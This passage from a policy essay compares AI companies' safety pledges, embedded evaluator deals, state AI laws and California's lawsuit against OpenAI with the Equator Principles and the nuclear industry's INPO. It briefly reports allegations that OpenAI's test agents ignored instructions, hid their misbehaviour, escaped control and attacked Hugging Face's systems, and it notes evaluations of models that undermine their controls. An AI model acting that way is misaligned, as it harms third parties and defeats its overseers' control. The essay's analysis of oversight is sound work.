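Editorial control was the hard part. As late as 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets, or that evaluators would take secrets to a competitor. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. The worry about secrets is legitimate, but protecting them can conflict with the purpose of the evaluation. For example, if a company's training method makes its model deceptive, an evaluator may have to reveal the method to explain the danger.

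By mid-November both companies had agreed terms with evaluators, and the terms differ considerably.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | METR with employee-like access; SecureBio and Accenture's AI business Faculty with less | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | For METR, roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Set separately for each assessment |
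| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack messages; substantive talks only with pre-approved staff unless OpenAI is brought in |
| Publication | No veto over METR's findings; narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public | OpenAI can redact confidential information; evaluators can disclose that it made major redactions |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR may criticise a redaction publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed, so readers will at least learn that the two sides disagreed. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit with the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access, is reviewing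 only one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company shows safety evidence to outsiders, who then publish their conclusions, because publishing all of it would help attackers or competitors. The public would have to trust METR, which Anthropic chose, instead of Anthropic itself. That is an improvement only if METR is independent.

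OpenAI's programme consists of shorter, narrower projects. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception and manipulation (Transluce, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). METR will make two assessments connected with OpenAI's largest training run of one type. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

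These are real investigations by competent organisations, and Apollo has secured the right to explain publicly what it could not examine. But the evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff. Conversations matter because an engineer can point to a problem the evaluator didn't know to look for. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

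OpenAI connected the programme to a different promise, writing that the assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the Accord, but concludes that it has not kept Altman's promise. He appears to be right on both points. The Accord requires an independent evaluator but no particular level of access, so a company that has made both promises can fall short of the stricter one and still report that it is honouring its commitments.

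CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Either way, the remaining employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

### Laws that require a safety framework

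Since 2025, laws have begun to require some of what companies had promised voluntarily. These laws can require a company to publish a safety framework, to follow it, or both. Suppose a company publishes a framework committing it to test whether each new model can help people make biological weapons before releasing it, and then releases a model without the test. The company has broken the law if the law requires it to follow its framework, but not if the law only requires publication.

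| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Code issued in July 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| Duty | Under the Code, have a framework before putting a model on the market | Publish a framework and follow it | Publish a framework and implement it |
| Shortest deadline for reporting an incident | Two days, for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |

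The EU's AI Act sets binding duties, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. A company that makes general-purpose models with "systemic risk" can rely on the Code to show that it complies with the Act. If it doesn't sign the Code, it must show in some other way that it does equally well. The Code requires a company's framework to define tiers of risk by what models can do, including at least one tier that no current model has reached. The company must also estimate when its models might pass the highest tier. This closes a gap in the Seoul pledge, which let a company leave out any danger it hadn't yet encountered.

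California's SB 53 applies to large developers of frontier models and covers much the same dangers, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical text but allows penalties of up to US$3 million for repeat violations, compared with a maximum of US$1 million in California. Neither sum is large for companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which are seeking valuations of a trillion dollars or more. A public finding that a company had broken its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

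Even when a law requires a company to follow its safety framework, the company writes the framework and can remove an inconvenient promise before breaking it. SB 53 had been in force for less than two months when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and the law did not stop it. The law can, however, prevent a company from ignoring a promise it still has on its website.

Someone also has to find out that a company has ignored its framework, because reading the framework doesn't reveal whether the company ran the tests it describes. Illinois' SB 315 addresses this with audits from 2028. In California, the authorities depend mostly on what companies report until a whistleblower, an incident or an investigation reveals a breach.

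These state laws could still lose their force. A December 2025 executive order targeted state regulation of AI, but Zhang and colleagues note that overriding such laws generally takes an act of Congress.

### Safety promises in court

A voluntary pledge can also gain legal weight through laws not written for AI. On 16 November 2026, the day OpenAI announced its evaluators, California sued the company over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleged that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). It also accused the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That law prohibits unfair and fraudulent business practices.

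Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that part of the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of making deceptive public promises about safety and security while developing models that it knew ignored instructions, hid their misbehaviour and attacked other companies' systems. The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that the tests were under strict control. On this theory, a company can be liable for promising safety and not delivering it, even if it never had to make the promise.

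No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified. Since the attack, it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI had called the attack a "warning shot", but the state considers it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test dangerous models in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

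If the suit establishes that public promises create liability, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less, or to word its framework so vaguely that nobody can prove a breach. SB 53 and the RAISE Act limit this response because they require large developers to publish a framework.

On 30 September, the day after the Accord, a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The FTC can act against deceptive business practices in every state, so it could pursue a misleading safety promise even where no AI law applies. Besides a penalty, California wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up any profits from the practices at issue. Such an order would give OpenAI safety obligations that it did not write and cannot revise.

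## How far the banks' record predicts AI companies' conduct

AI companies have made safety pledges only since 2023, too recently to show how such promises hold up over time. The Equator Principles have existed for 23 years and have gone through four versions, several public scandals and the loss of some of their biggest members. If the two arrangements are alike in the ways that matter, the banks' record gives some idea of what to expect from AI companies.

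### The argument from analogy

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Equator Principles and the AI pledges work in the same way. Firms sign them voluntarily and report on themselves, neither arrangement has its own regulator, and a firm that breaks its promise mainly risks its reputation.
2. The banks' arrangement produced certain patterns. For example, the group could delist a bank for a missing report but not for a harmful loan.
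3. The features that the two arrangements share caused those patterns.
4. The AI pledges will therefore produce the same patterns.

The analogy between the banks' commitments and those of AI companies was accurate until the end of 2025. Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a public authority can now enforce some of their promises. The analogy now fits best for promises that no law covers.

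The claim about causes is harder to defend. The four big American banks may have left the Equator Principles mostly because of American politics, in which case we can learn little from their exits about how self-regulation affects its members. But banks are not alone in tolerating bad conduct. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, shared the features in premise 1 and had never expelled a company for poor performance either.

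Nobody appears to have published this comparison, so other researchers have not yet criticised the predictions that follow from it. The nearest precedent is *Developing Artificial Intelligence Sustainably* (2020) by Myers and Nejkov, two IFC lawyers who drafted a code of 12 principles for the IFC's technology clients and believed it reflected the core values of the Performance Standards. They drew on the content of the standards but did not examine how banks had behaved after adopting them.

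Others have looked to different industries. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, draw lessons from aviation and nuclear power, where they consider industry bodies key to better safety. Gutierrez, Marchant and Tournas (2020), in *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Historical Uses of Soft Law Governance*, study non-binding rules for earlier technologies. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors* cites the unravelling of GFANZ, an alliance of financial firms with climate pledges, as a warning.

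The banks' record is a better test of whether pledges work without a regulator than the record of voluntary bodies in aviation and nuclear power. Those bodies succeeded in industries where governments can ground aircraft and shut down reactors, so their success does not show that pledges would work without that power.

### Five predictions and how they have fared

Anyone who uses the banks' history to make predictions in late 2026 already knows most of the AI companies' record, so a prediction that matches that record counts for less than one written down in 2023 would.

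| Prediction | Basis in the banks' record | Result for AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Signing outruns reporting | No reporting duty until 2006; many project names still missing | Holds |
| Missed reports bring punishment before bad conduct does | Delisting for missing reports but not for bad loans | Fails so far |
| Rules tighten after public incidents | Dakota Access led to changes in EP4 | Holds, and much faster |
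| Large firms leave or rewrite the rules when these become costly | Four big US banks left by March 2024 | Holds for one rewrite; OpenAI is a counterexample |
| Lasting force comes from contracts and law | Lenders can enforce covenants, but nobody can enforce the Principles themselves | Partly holds; too early to judge |

Reporting has lagged behind signing among AI companies, as it did among the banks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required companies to publish a safety framework, and eight of the 20 signatories had not done so 19 months later. The founding banks had at least not promised to report anything. This similarity is weak support for the analogy, because signing takes almost no effort and reporting takes work, so the same lag would probably appear under most voluntary codes.

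The prediction about punishment fails because the Seoul pledge has no secretariat to chase late reports and delist companies. The most serious action against an AI company so far, California's lawsuit against OpenAI, is about conduct.

A public event can partly replace a secretariat's reminders. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, wrote from the Paris AI summit of February 2025 that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 were releasing frameworks around that time. The banks' pattern could also recur under state law, because a prosecutor can show from a company's website that it has published no framework but needs inside information to prove that it skipped a test.

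In both industries, rules tightened after an incident. The signatories adopted EP4 about three years after the protests at Standing Rock. AI companies promised embedded evaluators and signed the White House Accord less than three months after the Hugging Face attack. Both EP4 and the Accord added procedures without ruling out any type of project or model. The order of events does not prove that the attack caused the changes, though the attack made them easier to demand. Rules can also loosen in quieter times, as when Anthropic, five months before the attack, dropped its commitment to pause.

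Anthropic's decision supports the prediction about burdensome rules. The company changed its own policy without leaving the Seoul pledge, whereas a bank cannot rewrite the Equator Principles alone and can only comply or leave. AI companies should therefore rewrite their policies more often than they leave the pledge, and rewrites attract less attention because the company remains a signatory.

OpenAI's pause and shelved release in September 2026 are a reason not to predict that every AI company will abandon a rule once it starts to hurt, even if they show only that a company will accept a large setback when continuing looks even worse.

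Law has arrived sooner for AI than the banks' history would suggest, since California's SB 53 took effect less than two years after the Seoul summit. But SB 53 may not last, because OpenAI has proposed a national framework that would override state laws. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, finds that the proposal specifies this preemption far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors the framework needs. If Congress adopted the preemption first, companies would lose their existing duties before the new ones worked.

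Contracts have played a smaller part. The published terms of AI companies' agreements with their evaluators do not require a company to delay a model after a bad finding, whereas a loan covenant could require such a delay.

### Where the analogy breaks down

The two arrangements also differ in at least seven ways that could affect compliance, and most of these differences suggest that AI companies will keep an unsupported promise less reliably than banks do.

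| Difference | Banks | AI companies | Likely effect on AI companies' compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to change | Mainly the borrower | The company itself | Weaker |
| Source of the standard | The IFC | Mostly the company | Weaker |
| Checks by competitors | Co-lenders can read the same consultant's report | Competitors normally can't see one another's internal tests | Weaker |
| People harmed | Often known in advance | Usually unknown until an incident | Weaker before an incident, perhaps stronger afterwards |
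| Number of firms | 126 | A handful at the frontier | Stronger |
| Pace of change | Revisions three to seven years apart | New models months apart | Mostly weaker |
| Competitive stake | Usually the income from one loan | Possibly the company's place in the market | Weaker |

When a bank demands a better resettlement plan, the dam company does most of the work and pays most of the cost. An AI company that demands more safety tests imposes the work and cost on itself. The people who want to release the model and those who want to delay it work for the same chief executive, and no outside lender can withhold the next payment. Self-policing does have the advantage of direct control, since an AI company can stop a training run the day it decides to, while a bank has to persuade a borrower.

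The IFC's standards give banks and their critics a common measure. NGOs could judge the East African pipeline by rules that TotalEnergies had not written. AI companies, by contrast, each set their own thresholds and level of transparency, as a commentary in Fortune (2026) notes. A critic can show that a company broke its own framework, but this is harder when the framework is vague. The EU's Code of Practice partly supplies a common measure for the companies that sign it.

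AI companies have no close equivalent to co-lenders. A lenient bank may still finance a well-run dam because five stricter banks lend to the same project. Each AI company builds its own model, so a careful company's tests don't make a careless competitor's model safer. Competition also gives companies a reason to keep their methods secret from the people best able to judge those methods.

People in a valley usually learn about a dam before it floods their land, so they can organise, find a lawyer and write to the banks. Nobody knows in advance whom a future AI model might harm, so those people can't be consulted or asked for their consent. After an incident, though, the victims of AI may be in a stronger position than people displaced by a dam. Displaced farmers often have little money and live far from the bank's headquarters, whereas the Hugging Face attack hit a technology company and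 led a US state to sue.

The clearest advantage AI commitments have over the Equator Principles is the small number of frontier developers. Journalists, regulators and evaluators can follow a few companies closely, while no NGO could follow all the deals of 126 banks. Each developer also has its own reputation, so belonging to a group does less to shield it from criticism. But with so few companies, each refusal to take part matters more.

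AI develops so quickly that a review every three years, like the banks', would miss several generations of models. The pace also gives a company more opportunities to rewrite its rules, often just when a new model is about to reach a threshold. Frequent revision can also correct mistakes sooner, so whether it helps depends on who has to approve the changes.

The competitive stake is probably the most important difference, and the earlier comparison of costs and penalties can show why. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI company has revenue of US$40 billion a year and that following its safety framework would delay its next model by three months. If the delay costs it a tenth of that quarter's revenue, compliance costs US$1 billion, 500 times what the resettlement plan cost the bank in the earlier example.

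If a breach had a 13 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed US$7.7 billion to make compliance more profitable. Even if outsiders were certain to detect the breach, the penalty would have to exceed US$1 billion, but the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is US$1 million. A large loss of customers, a court order to give up profits or a ban on releasing the model could cost the company enough. So could a disaster that ruined the company, but managers who think a disaster unlikely will give it little weight.

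### Why self-policing worked better at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators faced a disaster of that kind in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The industry then created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect its own plants. In *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill examined INPO as a model for the oil industry. It reported that teams of about 20 people, many of them employees of other utilities, spent two weeks at each of the 66 nuclear sites every two years.

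INPO graded each site from 1 (the best) to 5. At a private annual meeting, its president read out the grades to the chief executives of all 26 utilities, and an executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A plant graded 5 had to shut down. The industry's mutual insurer could also see the grades, and charged better plants lower premiums. According to the commission, the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing cover from any utility that left INPO.

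INPO established its authority at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors had reported employees asleep on the job. INPO was dissatisfied with the owner's response, and its concerns prompted the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to order a shutdown. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988.

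Several conditions made this possible. The operators had a common interest in preventing accidents, because another meltdown anywhere could have turned the public against every plant. Reddy adds, in a blog post on AI liability, that operators could have to help pay for one another's accidents. Operators had little reason to hide good practice, since most utilities then had regional monopolies and did not compete for customers. INPO paid its experts as much as the industry did, and the NRC could close a plant that ignored the inspectors.

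INPO kept its grades secret from the public, whereas campaigners have asked banks for public disclosure. The grades still had an effect because people with power over each plant saw them. An unpublished report on an AI model could work the same way if a regulator or insurer read it and could act on it. It would have much less effect if only the company's own board read it, as the Accord allows.

INPO's own effect on safety is uncertain. Emergency shutdowns became less frequent after the 1980s, but the government's rules also changed, and every American nuclear utility belonged to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, gives the utilities' own teams most of the credit in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

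Newer nuclear companies are less willing to join INPO. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors belongs to INPO's programme for suppliers. Some of the others think it is too early to commit. The NRC's chair has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify fewer government inspections, which could weaken the authority that backed INPO at Peach Bottom.

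AI companies meet few of these conditions. A serious accident at one of them might bring new laws for all of them, but the company's customers might also move to its competitors. The commission also described what can happen without a strong regulator. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme four years later, after Bear Stearns and others had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

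### What could supply the missing parts

AI companies could still get some of what INPO had and the banks lack. Outside verification is the most urgent, because insurers need information to price a risk and a complaints body needs evidence to judge a case.

The embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI are a start, but each company chose its own and can end the arrangement. A permanent body would be harder to dismiss. The Lawfare article *Adapting Financial Regulation’s Institutional Model for Frontier AI* proposes one modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. The AI industry would fund it, and a federal agency would supervise it. Anthropic has proposed a testing regime modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a larger role for government.

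Such a body would be affordable. INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of US$99 million in 2010. If the six companies that signed the Accord split that budget equally, each would pay US$16.5 million a year. Hiring would be harder, because the people who can examine a frontier model can also earn a great deal by building one. INPO solved this by matching industry pay and borrowing staff from its members, but staff on loan from an AI company would see its competitors' secrets.

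The main objection is that nobody yet knows exactly what the inspectors should measure. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that most of the methods, thresholds and assessor institutions they would need don't exist yet. A nuclear inspector can check a pump against a specification, but there is no such specification for a model that might deceive its tester. Inspectors could still begin with narrow questions, such as whether the company ran the tests in its framework and reported the results accurately. Starting now is better than waiting because evaluators develop better methods partly by doing the work.

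Industry capture is also a risk. The American Petroleum Institute set safety standards for oil drilling while lobbying for oil companies, and industry officials told the Deepwater Horizon commission that the institute's standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The companies behind the Accord also plan to set their own standards. A federal supervisor with the power to reject weak standards would reduce this risk, though companies would lobby the supervisor too.

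Wang and colleagues suggest an easier step. Six months after signing a pledge, companies could publish a report explaining what they had done about each commitment and what they would not have done without the pledge. This would help show whether signing changed their conduct, which the banks' reports leave unclear. An outsider would still have to check the report, since the companies would be describing their own conduct.

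Contracts could give other parties a reason to check an AI company's conduct. A large customer, such as a hospital group, could demand audit rights, prompt notice of serious incidents, and the right to cancel if the company abandoned its safety framework. In a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company notes that the board's proposed practices for financial institutions already discuss access rights and pooled audits. In a pooled audit, ten banks that use the same model would pay for one inspection and share the result, much as lenders to a dam share one consultant.

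The AI company and its customer would both bear the cost, through inspections, legal work and perhaps higher prices. A customer mostly cares about risks to itself, such as leaked data or wrong answers, just as a lender mostly cares about repayment. It also has less leverage than a lender, because it needs the model and the company may have thousands of other customers. And some dangers arise before there is a customer, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

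Investors come in earlier, so they more closely resemble project lenders. They could release a large investment in instalments and make each one depend on an evaluator's report. Myers and Nejkov proposed a related scale of expected practices that became more demanding as a company matured. An investor who insisted on such terms might lose the deal to one who didn't, just as signatory banks can be undercut. Banks that finance data centres under the Equator Principles do not fill this gap, because the IFC's standards cover matters such as land, water and workers at the site, not what the models can do.

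Insurers could reward companies for good inspection results, as the nuclear insurer does. Premiums could be very high for catastrophic risks, and the main objection is that insurers have almost no record of large AI accidents from which to estimate those risks. A company can also become less careful when an insurer pays for its mistakes, so its premium has to depend on its conduct. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that poor transparency at AI companies makes it hard to verify safety claims and assign liability after harm, and proposes standard safety documentation. Insurers would need much the same records before covering a company.

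A complaints body would be open to people who have no contract with the company. A researcher, an employee or the victim of an attack could ask whether the company had followed its published framework, and the body could request the test records and publish a finding. Myers and Nejkov's draft code went further than the Equator Principles by calling for affected people to have access to courts and public authorities as well as consultation and redress.

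The body would need technical staff, secure premises and enough money to resist a company's lawyers. It would have to accept only complaints about alleged breaches of safety commitments, or ordinary grievances about chatbots would overwhelm it. The most serious objection is that outsiders would seldom know about a breach in time. Hardly anyone outside an AI company can see that it skipped a test in the way a farmer can see that his replacement field is missing. Most useful complaints would probably come from employees, who would need legal protection against dismissal to complain safely.
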